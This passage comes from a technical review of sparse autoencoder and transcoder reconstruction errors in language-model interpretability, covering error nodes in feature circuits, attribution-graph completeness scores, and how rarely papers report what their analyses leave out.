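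Engels and colleagues tested 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, taken from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 texts, fitted the matrices on 150,000 of them, and scored the predictions on the rest. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. This also excluded the first token's massive activations.

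They scored the predictions with R², the share of variance that a prediction explains. For the error vector, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, which they summarise as about half. It was lower for SAEs with more features and for those with more active features per token. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with R² between 0.70 and 0.95, which they summarise as over 90%.

The matrices did more than correct for shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If the matrices had picked up only this, the predicted errors would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

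Shi and colleagues point out that the score for the error vector is an average of R² values, one for each coordinate, and that some coordinates vary much more than others. "About half" therefore does not necessarily mean half of the total error.

*Example (invented numbers): an average R² of 0.5*

*An error has two coordinates. The first has a variance of 99, and the prediction explains 10% of it. The second has a variance of 1, and the prediction explains 90% of it. The average R² is 0.5, but the prediction explains only 9.9 + 0.9 = 10.8 of the total variance of 100, or about 11%.*

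The summary seems fair in at least one case. For a 16,384-feature SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues report that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal in length. Shi and colleagues add that a successful prediction shows only that the error has some structure, not that the structure consists of features people could understand.

Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but they mostly struggle with the same tokens in the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes at the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active features. They could predict a larger SAE's error well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by the same constant for every token, though the predictions were worse when the SAEs differed greatly in size.

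The linear and nonlinear parts differ in several ways, as the table shows.

| Test | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Change as SAEs get larger, in middle layers | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| How well the activation predicts its squared length | Better | Worse |
| Variance that a new SAE leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| How well descriptions predict the new SAE's features | About 5 percentage points better | About 5 percentage points worse |
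| Loss recovered by restoring it | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |

These results suggest that the linear part contains more unlearned features, but the differences are small in the two tests that involved training new SAEs. A new SAE trained only on the linear part still left more than half of it unexplained, so that part can't consist only of features that a second SAE would learn.

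Engels and colleagues also checked their interpretation on artificial data, using an SAE's reconstructions as if they were a model's activations. They added noise to these activations, to imitate the dense part, or to the SAE's output, to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates of the dense part and the mistakes closely followed the amount of noise added, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. They concluded that the linear error is probably mostly unlearned features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear error is probably mostly the SAE's own mistakes. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method didn't work as expected, even without noise. The conclusion therefore depends on real activations resembling the artificial data made from SAE reconstructions.

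The medical SAEs fit this account. O'Neill and colleagues found that their SAEs had smaller errors than Gemma Scope's and that a matrix predicted those errors less well, as one would expect if the SAEs had learned more of the relevant features. They conclude that SAEs of a reasonable size can learn every feature needed in a specialised field. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a matrix can fail to predict missing features that overlap with learned ones, and the nonlinear part of the error remains unexplained.

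### Structure that is not a sum of a few directions

If missing features were the only problem, making SAEs larger should eventually remove the error. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and Shi and colleagues give the result as:

fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 · (number of features)^−0.317

According to this curve, an SAE with 16,384 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with about a million leaves 22%. The curve levels off at 18.6%, however many features are added. This floor is higher than the nonlinear error, so even an enormous SAE would apparently leave some linear error too. Shi and colleagues stress that the floor is an extrapolation beyond the largest SAEs measured here, and does not prove that every method would hit the same limit.

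Part of the reconstruction error may come from noise-like structure in the activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with SAEs trained on random noise of the same dimension. Shi and colleagues report that the error scaled as the number of features to the power −0.26 for GPT-2 and about −0.04 for noise, so using ten times as many features reduces the error by about 45% for GPT-2 and 9% for noise. If a model's activations contain something like noise, adding features will do little to reduce the error it causes.

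Some of the error may also come from curved features. Earlier work cited by Engels and colleagues found circular features in Mistral and Llama. An SAE can represent points on a circle only with straight directions. With eight evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the worst-placed point is 22.5 degrees from the nearest direction, and 15% of its squared length goes into the error. With 16 directions, the worst case is about 4%. Adding directions can make the error as small as one likes, but the SAE then uses more and more of them on a single circle. Halving the distance between neighbouring directions takes about twice as many directions on a curve, but about 32 times as many on a five-dimensional surface.

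In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each layer, they measured how quickly the error fell as SAEs grew. They also estimated how many dimensions the activations locally varied in and how strongly the activations curved. These geometric measures predicted how quickly the error fell at layers left out of the fit, and captured variation that a layer's depth alone did not reliably explain.

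To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions controlled how quickly error fell as SAEs grew, and curvature controlled how much error remained in the largest ones. There is less evidence that real models have an error floor, a level below which larger SAEs cannot reduce the error. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor. At the six layers with at least three sizes, the estimated floors followed the predicted order. But Shi and colleagues point out that curvature alone does not prove that an infinitely large SAE would have any error left.

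Curved features could also cause an SAE to leave ordinary ones in the error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an SAE can learn far fewer of the language model's features than it has features of its own. This can happen if using more of the SAE's features to cover a common curved feature reduces the loss more than using them to learn rare features. The paper's discussion of whether real SAEs behave this way is preliminary.

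### Mistakes the SAE makes itself

Even an SAE with the right features can choose the wrong ones for a particular activation, because its encoder selects them in a single quick step. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the feature directions of Gemma Scope SAEs and the number of active features, but choosing the active features with a slower search. The search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. At least judging by this search, poor selection by the encoder explains little of the nonlinear error.

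The directions an SAE learns may themselves be wrong. In slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang, Wang and Wang conclude from a mathematical analysis that, unless the true features are extremely sparse, a standard SAE generally shrinks some of them and loses others altogether. Shi and colleagues add a simpler cause: some features in an SAE never become active, so they take up space in the dictionary without reconstructing anything.

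Earlier parts of the network can predict some of the error. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of the preceding attention output, MLP output and residual stream to predict 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. Such predictions could help researchers trace some of what an error node carries in a circuit, but most of the error would remain unexplained. The layer's own SAE reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but that figure is hard to interpret because the nonlinear error is calculated partly from the same reconstruction.

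### Which features can stay in the error

Dorrell uses theory to work out what an SAE could leave out even if training had gone as well as possible. Such an SAE can omit a feature only if no small adjustment to a learned feature would capture some of the missing one and lower the loss, since otherwise the SAE would not yet be at its optimum.

Let u be the direction of a missing feature, s its strength minus its average strength, and σ² the variance of that strength. For each learned feature, with direction w, the omission is stable only if:

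λ · min(s) / σ² ≤ −cos(w, u) ≤ λ · max(s) / σ²

The minimum and maximum are taken over the tokens where the learned feature is off. If a missing feature varies widely on those tokens, the range is wide and the condition is easy to meet.

*Example (invented numbers): two features missing from an SAE*

*An SAE has a "dog" feature, and λ is 1. A missing feature has a strength of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.05 and its variance is about 0.25.*

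*Suppose the missing feature is "formal writing", which occurs with or without dogs. When "dog" is off, s ranges from −0.05 to 4.95. The condition allows any cosine similarity from −1 to about 0.2, so the SAE can leave the feature out unless its direction is too close to that of "dog".*

*Now suppose it is "labrador", which never occurs when "dog" is off. On those tokens s is always −0.05, so the minimum and maximum are the same, and the only cosine similarity allowed is about 0.2. If the two directions start at right angles, the SAE can lower its loss by tilting "dog" towards "labrador".*

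Features that occur independently of everything the SAE has learned can therefore remain in the error, while a subtype of a learned feature tends to be partly absorbed into the broader one. A researcher studying a "dog" feature might then be looking at part of "labrador" without realising it. In intermediate cases, where a missing feature is strong when a learned feature is on and weak otherwise, the omission is unstable only if the two features' directions are roughly opposite.

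Dorrell tested the theory on SAEs for GPT-2 small. On web text like the training data, a related condition on pairs of learned features held for all of the roughly 14 million pairs tested. The condition on errors failed most clearly when the SAEs processed code. The features involved responded to spaces and indentation in code but to formatting or unusual characters in web text. The SAEs apparently left out structure that would have been worth learning from code.

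The conditions apply only to an idealised version of the older objective that leaves out the constraints of a real encoder. They are also necessary but not sufficient, so they can rule out some omissions but can't show that a particular feature is in the error.

### How much the error matters to the model

In 2024, Gurnee reported that SAE errors can affect a model more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's next-word probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare sets of probabilities. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, since changing only the length of the activations had almost no effect. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio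 was 0.9 to 1.7.

Random points may be too easy a comparison, an explanation Gurnee also raised. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may make little use of the directions in which they hardly vary. Suppose a model uses 500 of its 1,000 dimensions. A random error of length 10 spreads over all 1,000, so its component in the 500 the model uses has a length of only about 7. An SAE error of the same length might lie entirely within those 500.

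Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic comparisons. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier moved each activation towards another one, but this also subtracts the original activation, which itself has a large effect. Lee and Heimersheim took the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled it to the length of the SAE error, and added it to the original activation. The SAE reconstructions still had a much larger effect than changes in random directions, but their effect was generally close to that of the realistic changes, and nearly the same at layer 6. The results varied considerably between layers, so the more realistic comparison resolves most of the puzzle but perhaps not all of it.

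Later work supports the concern about the comparison. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity could differ by a factor of about 70 between directions, so an error's length alone is a poor guide to its effect.

Even given this reply, SAE errors are not harmless. The difference between two real activations contains the features their texts don't share, so an SAE error seems to disturb the model about as much as swapping in some content from another text. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives another reason to think something is missing. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output until they pass a certain size, but artificial activations assembled from SAE features lacked this stability, even when their features had realistic statistics.

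Both parts of the error affect predictions, even though the nonlinear part may consist largely of mistakes the SAE introduced. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model recovered lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The total effect can be large. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier test in which inserting a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

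These figures are averages over many tokens, and a small part of an activation can matter far more for a particular behaviour than its size suggests. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with the Jacobian lens in which Anthropic researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part, built from directions linked to words the model might say, held only 6–7% of the variance in a typical case. Swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped. This shows that an SAE could explain more than 90% of the variance and still miss what determines an answer, though the experiment did not test whether SAEs do miss the small part.

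An SAE can also use many features to represent a direction that has little effect on the model's output. In another study that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent the direction with the most variance, even though changing the model's activations along that direction had no effect after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two features for the same direction.

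## How much of a circuit's success comes from its error nodes?

Researchers who build circuits from SAE or transcoder features usually include error nodes, each of which supplies whatever the features at one layer and token position failed to reconstruct. The circuits often work much worse without these nodes, so a good score may depend heavily on parts that nobody can interpret.

In the tests so far, circuits relied strongly on the errors in the residual stream and much less on those in attention and MLP outputs. But the errors alone were not enough to do the tasks.

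### Why circuit methods keep the errors

Errors add up when researchers replace several layers with reconstructions at once, because each later SAE receives activations that the earlier replacements have changed from those it saw in training. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual stream at four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B. With ordinary SAEs, the prediction loss rose by 1.6 to 2.4, which typically cuts the probability of the correct next token to between roughly a fifth and a tenth of its usual value.

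The damage from replacing different layers can overlap. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing four layers together did less harm than the total harm from replacing each one separately, especially when the SAEs used few features per token.

Adding the errors back prevents all of this damage, however poor the reconstructions are. Suppose one value in an MLP's output is 10. The error node supplies 1 if the transcoder produces 9, and 50 if it produces −40. The total is 10 either way, so even a transcoder with random features would match the original model exactly. The exact match that Ameisen and colleagues obtain on each prompt is therefore no evidence that the features are right.

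The circuit is guaranteed to match the original model only while nothing is changed. Researchers can learn more by removing the error nodes, measuring how much influence comes from them, or changing a feature and checking whether the original model reacts as the circuit predicts.

### Removing error nodes from a feature circuit

Marks and colleagues call their circuits sparse feature circuits. They treat every SAE feature and every SAE error as a possible node, estimate how much each one affects the output, and keep those whose estimated effect is above a threshold. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half.

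Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because a neuron is a single number, while an error node is a vector and can carry far more information. They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage. Also removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform.

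The residual-stream SAEs were not noticeably less accurate than the others. What differed was the harm their errors did, as the table shows.

| SAEs trained on | Variance explained | Rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream after each layer | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

This is probably because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have written. If an SAE misses something there, later layers lose it too, unless one of them can recompute it. An error in one MLP's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

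The features were still necessary. When Marks and colleagues left every SAE error in place and ablated only a few nodes of the circuit, the model could no longer do the task.

Another of their experiments suggests that, in at least one case, the errors held little of the information that mattered. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and it came to rely on gender. Its circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers removed the 55 that they judged irrelevant to profession, leaving the rest of the model running. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

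They then retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies, and its answers matched gender only 52.0% of the time. If the SAE errors had contained much usable information about gender, the classifier could have learned to rely on it again. This test covered one kind of information in a very small model, so it is only weak evidence about errors in general.

Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes tended to account for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs. They suggest using this share to measure an SAE's quality.

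### What an average faithfulness score can hide

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, extended this work to the larger Gemma-2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs. They used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". As in Pythia-70M, removing the residual-stream errors did far more damage than removing the other errors.

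The team calculated faithfulness for each prompt and then averaged the results. Some scores were extremely high or low, as Miller and colleagues had found for the indirect-object circuit. These scores came mostly from prompts where the model barely preferred the right verb.

To avoid this, the team kept only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which the full model favoured the right verb by a logit difference of more than 4. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, mean faithfulness fell from 0.833 to 0.526.

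Even the lower figure is a mean that fits few individual prompts, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. A researcher who saw only the mean might conclude that the circuit captures half of the mechanism, when it may capture most of it for some prompts and hardly any for others.

The drop does not show that the scores for Pythia-70M were too high. Marks and colleagues average performance over all the prompts before dividing to calculate faithfulness, which avoids these outliers. The AI Safety Camp team also chose its nodes by plain attribution patching instead of integrated gradients.

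### Restoring features after removing the errors

The most influential error nodes in the Gemma-2 2B circuit were at the last word ("hate" in the example) before the verb, and they formed a long chain through the layers. The team suspected that these nodes contained partly built versions of a layer 18 feature that marks a plural subject. If a model builds a feature gradually over several layers, an SAE trained on one of those layers may get only a fragment of it and leave that fragment in the error. Anthropic researchers had earlier proposed this idea and called it cross-layer superposition.

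To test it, the team replaced the residual-stream errors at that position with their averages in every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored some of the later features to their values in the unmodified model. This should repair the circuit if the errors mattered only because they helped compute those features.

Restoring the 25 or so most important features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the test. Restoring one feature was not enough, and restoring features only at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

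Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through a few dozen features that the SAEs capture. However, the restored values came from a run in which the errors were present, so the errors had helped produce them. The experiment shows where the errors' influence goes without showing what the errors contain.

The errors might contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. The team found this a little odd, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss something as common as verb agreement. They also considered whether the errors held older, redundant mechanisms left over from training, but removing the errors seemed to do too much damage for the mechanisms to be redundant.

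A less interesting explanation is that the reconstructions are unusual inputs. Later MLPs may fail on them even if no specific information is missing. Adding the error may then help only because it makes the activation look normal again. If so, most of the benefit should come from the nonlinear part of the error, which Engels and colleagues attribute mainly to the SAE's own mistakes. The team did not test the linear and nonlinear parts separately.

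Some of their results are hard to explain if the errors only keep the activations normal. When they inserted only the error terms from a sentence whose subject had a different grammatical number into the original sentence, the model shifted towards the other verb form, so the errors must carry some information about the sentence. Setting the errors to zero should also disturb the model more than setting them to their averages. Yet restoring features worked better with zeros, and 100 features per layer at layers 16–19 were enough to bring faithfulness back to 1.0. The errors could still both carry information and keep the activations normal.

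No single layer seemed to be responsible. Removing the errors from a few neighbouring layers in the first part of the model usually left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, but removing them from all of layers 11–18 reduced it to about 0.3. These results fit a feature that builds up gradually, but other components may also have compensated for the smaller removals.

The team hoped to settle the question with a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several layers and so might capture a feature spread across them. But many of the crosscoder's features never became active, and the team could not train it well enough to use.

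### How to score an attribution graph

In an attribution graph, error nodes influence later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a researcher tracing an answer backwards has to stop when reaching one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

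To measure how common this is, they first take the absolute value of every link in the graph and scale the links so that each node's inputs add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix A and add up the influence along paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A contains the direct links, A² contains the two-link paths, and so on. I is the identity matrix. Two scores are calculated from these values.

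- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens, as opposed to error nodes.
- The completeness score is the share of all nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, as opposed to error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

The replacement score is stricter, because an error anywhere along a path counts against the whole path.

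*Example (invented numbers): the same errors on a short and a long path*

*In a simple chain, every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. With two links between the token and the output, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With four links, it is about 0.41.*

Ameisen and colleagues scored a graph of how their 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the gap in replacement scores. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

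So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes. The scores also treat attention patterns as fixed, and because they use absolute values, they do not distinguish features that support the answer from features that oppose it.

Without corrections, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top next word only half the time. Its transcoder used 88 features per token and left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unreconstructed. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the best-known case studies, left 21.7% unreconstructed even with 235 features per token.

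Experiments that change features give the graphs some support. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But to change the model's answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect that such experiments capture only part of the mechanism, and the error nodes may contain some of the rest.

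### What pruning does to the scores

People usually read pruned graphs, which score lower. By default, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of it. They then keep the links that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about one link in 500.

The completeness score of a pruned graph counts the removed nodes as errors. A score of 0.70, as in the default graph for the acronym prompt, therefore reflects both what the transcoder failed to capture and what the researchers pruned. A reader needs the full graph's score to separate the two.

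### What open replications found

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint effort by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode to reproduce attribution graphs on smaller, open models such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of the original findings. But in many cases, error nodes were so common that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

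They also found that, for a given final graph size, they got a more accurate graph by training a transcoder with five to ten times too many active features and then pruning the graph than by training a very sparse transcoder and pruning little.

Some attempts to improve the transcoders reduced one kind of error without making the graphs more complete. Adding a direct linear route from an MLP's input to its output improved reconstruction, but the replacement score was usually lower than for ordinary transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues think the extra route may pass on errors from earlier layers.

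In another experiment, they retrained all of GPT-2's transcoders together so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's without error nodes. The gap between the two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705, which means that error nodes accounted for slightly more of the influence in the graphs even though the model depended on them less to match the original's predictions.

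### Reducing the errors that build up

Poduval and colleagues tried to stop errors from building up by changing what the SAEs learn. Much of a later layer's activation is predictable from an earlier one, because the residual stream carries information forward. Ordinary SAEs have to learn that shared information again at each layer. Instead, the researchers fit a matrix A and a constant c that predict the later activation from the earlier one, and train the later SAE only on what remains:

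remainder = later activation − (A · earlier activation + c)

The method rebuilds the later activation by applying A and c to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the later SAE's reconstruction of the remainder. If a replacement at the earlier layer shifts the later activation in the predicted way, subtracting the prediction removes that shift, so the later SAE receives an input more like the ones it was trained on.

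In Gemma-2-9B, this roughly halved the increase in loss from replacing several layers in one run, from 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs to 0.74–1.09. When each of the new SAEs received activations from the unmodified model instead, the loss rose by only 0.03–0.06. Most of the remaining increase therefore came from errors building up between layers rather than from poor reconstruction of clean activations.

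The results for Pythia-1.4B were less consistent. The new SAEs preserved the model's predictions better with 160 or 320 features per token, but ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest numbers of features. The new SAEs also explained less of the variance (78–86%, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs). Ordinary SAEs scored higher in all eight comparisons on a test of removing an unwanted association without harming the main task.

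The method still needs error nodes, since a rise in loss of 0.74 is still large. It also uses the matrix A to approximate much of what several layers do, and nobody has explained that matrix in terms of features. Some of the improvement may therefore come from approximating the model more closely without explaining it any better.

### Small errors and the wrong mechanism

A transcoder could in principle have no error on its training data and still compute its outputs differently from the MLPs it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and found slight signs of it. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better, but their replacement models responded to changes a little less like the original model did.

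Training may even push cross-layer transcoders to misrepresent the model, because it penalises them for using many active features. Suppose a model recognises "Copenhagen" in an early layer, uses that to activate "Denmark" in a middle layer, and then uses "Denmark" to choose its answer. An accurate description needs both features. But a cross-layer "Copenhagen" feature can write directly to all the later layers, so it can also supply the contribution that "Denmark" should have made. If "Copenhagen" nearly always activates "Denmark" in the training data, leaving out the "Denmark" feature makes the reconstruction only slightly worse and may reduce the penalty.

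The resulting graph would show one step where the model took two. It could also get a higher replacement score, because a shorter path has fewer places for errors to enter. Cross-layer transcoders' higher replacement scores are therefore weak evidence that they describe the model better.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders for this kind of mismatch by comparing how the transcoder and the MLP respond to very small changes in their input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means they respond in the same way. It was also about 0.3 with only the features that closely resemble single neurons, and just 0.05 with only the remaining features.

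Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They see this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer links do not match the original computation, and connect it to work by Lange and colleagues (2026) on unfaithful cross-layer transcoders. But they tested only two transcoders, and a genuine feature spread over many neurons would also not resemble any single neuron.

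Making transcoders larger may not help much. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared in both. When they increased the transcoders' size from about 32,000 features to about a million, the number of shared features rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, and those features' share of all feature activity fell from 30% to 14%.

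They also tried using the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear correction. This left much more of the variance unexplained than the transcoders did, but it matched the original model's predictions better. Some of what transcoders reconstruct must therefore have little effect on the output. Keeping every neuron would give a replacement score of 1, with no error nodes, but it would also bring back the complexity the transcoder was meant to remove.

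## How often do papers report what they left out?

No published study appears to count how often interpretability papers report which components they leave out. The closest evidence comes from small audits of related questions, such as whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims and whether their code matches their descriptions. These audits found that papers often don't state important choices, but the audits can't show how common this is across the field.

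Existing reviews tend not to record what studies left out. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what language models know about syntax. It sorted the 140 mechanistic ones by method, by whether the researchers intervened on the model, by stage of training, and by whether they looked at small components or the whole model, but not by what they left out.

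Counting the papers that report what they left out would be feasible. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) did a similar count on a different topic, checking whether 120 papers mention how the language models they evaluate split numbers into tokens. Only 11 do, two of them only as background. In 83 of the papers, the models compared split numbers differently, and readers cannot tell how much this affected the results. A count for interpretability would need an equally narrow question, such as whether researchers report that the MLPs kept running while they tested a circuit.

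### What "complete" assumes

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that papers should state the assumptions their causal conclusions depend on. Two of those it lists concern omitted parts. Circuit completeness means that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways behind a behaviour. Feature completeness means that an SAE captures every feature that matters causally.

An experiment on only the chosen components cannot show whether others also matter. Suppose some attention heads carry the information that a subject is plural, and an MLP turns that information into a preference for "are". Patching the heads removes the whole preference, but so would removing the MLP. A researcher who tested only the heads could mistake them for the full mechanism. Barez and colleagues similarly note that an analysis might correctly find that an MLP retrieves a fact about Paris, yet miss other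 components that contribute to the same answer.

For SAEs, the assumption is that nothing important remains in the error term. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, explain how it can affect even a simple experiment. A researcher who changes the feature activations from z to z′ can keep the error e or drop it. With D for the feature directions and b for the SAE's constant, the edited activation h′ is then:

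error kept: h′ = b + Dz′ + e

error dropped: h′ = b + Dz′

If the researcher drops the error, the measured effect combines the change to the feature with the loss of everything the SAE missed. Suppose turning off a feature lowers the score for the right answer by 0.5, and losing the error lowers it by another 0.8. The measured fall would be 1.3, and the feature would seem more than twice as important as it is. Readers therefore need to know whether a paper kept or dropped the error.

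Keeping the error solves this problem but leaves the error unexplained. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 SAE studies and consider controls for reconstruction error to be among the stronger kinds of evidence for a feature's role in a mechanism. They add that a successful edit still doesn't show how the unmodified model works.

### Few papers list their assumptions

Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers for statements of this kind. The papers include the indirect-object study by Wang and colleagues and two prominent SAE studies from Anthropic. The table gives the results.

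| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it test whether those claims could be wrong? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it distinguish its validation scores from the assumptions it needs? | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The last question is whether papers treat a good score, such as high faithfulness, as enough to support a causal claim. Only two papers clearly separate scores from assumptions, and both are mainly about how such scores can mislead.

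Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field. The counts are still more useful than Lin and Liu's summaries of the papers, some of which are inaccurate. For example, they say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, although the circuit contains 26.

Lin and Liu also had two people independently code 30 papers, using only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Neither coder found a section on assumptions in any paper, but abstracts rarely list a paper's sections, so this adds little to the result from the ten papers.

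The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at least partly. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers, when about 42% agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on a study's limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as a reason for papers to state their assumptions more clearly. The disagreement also means that any estimate of how many papers disclose their omissions will depend heavily on what the researchers count as disclosure.

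The number of papers that treat a validation score as causal evidence is similarly uncertain. Lin and Liu counted 19 of the 30 when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they settled them against the papers.

### How an unstated choice can change a result

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examines a smaller choice that papers rarely mention, which is where in a text to test an SAE feature. To find out how much a feature matters, researchers often turn it off at one token, usually the one where it is most active, and measure how the model's predictions change. This leaves out every other token where the feature is active. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Noël studied, a typical feature was active at 31 to 367 positions in the test text, depending on the SAE.

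Each SAE determines where its own features are measured. Noël matched similar features across six Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer. For any two of these SAEs, only 30–48% of the matched features were most active at the same token. A comparison of two SAEs may therefore measure the same feature at different tokens, and readers could mistake the effect of the token for a difference between the SAEs.

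To test this, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point for each of two Gemma models. When each SAE used its own preferred tokens, differences between the SAEs in how much particular features mattered made up 7.6% of the variance in one model and 11.9% in the other. When all six used the same tokens, these figures fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Choosing the shared tokens differently gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so how much the second model's figure falls is uncertain.

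Leaving out special tokens can matter even more. One Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.863 on explained variance when Noël excluded the first position. Including it lowered the score to −3.5, far worse than always guessing the average activation. Someone who recalculated the score without knowing about the exclusion might conclude that the SAE was useless.

Noël then checked five papers that measure a feature's importance by turning it off. By Noël's count, none reports the position of the measurement, though Noël's table lists one as using a single hand-picked token. The audit covers only what the papers report, and Noël expects some of the researchers took precautions they did not describe. Noël's own earlier draft measured at the most active token and did not report that either. Its main conclusion, that a feature's causal importance depends on the SAE, no longer held once the position was controlled.

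### Choices that appear only in the code

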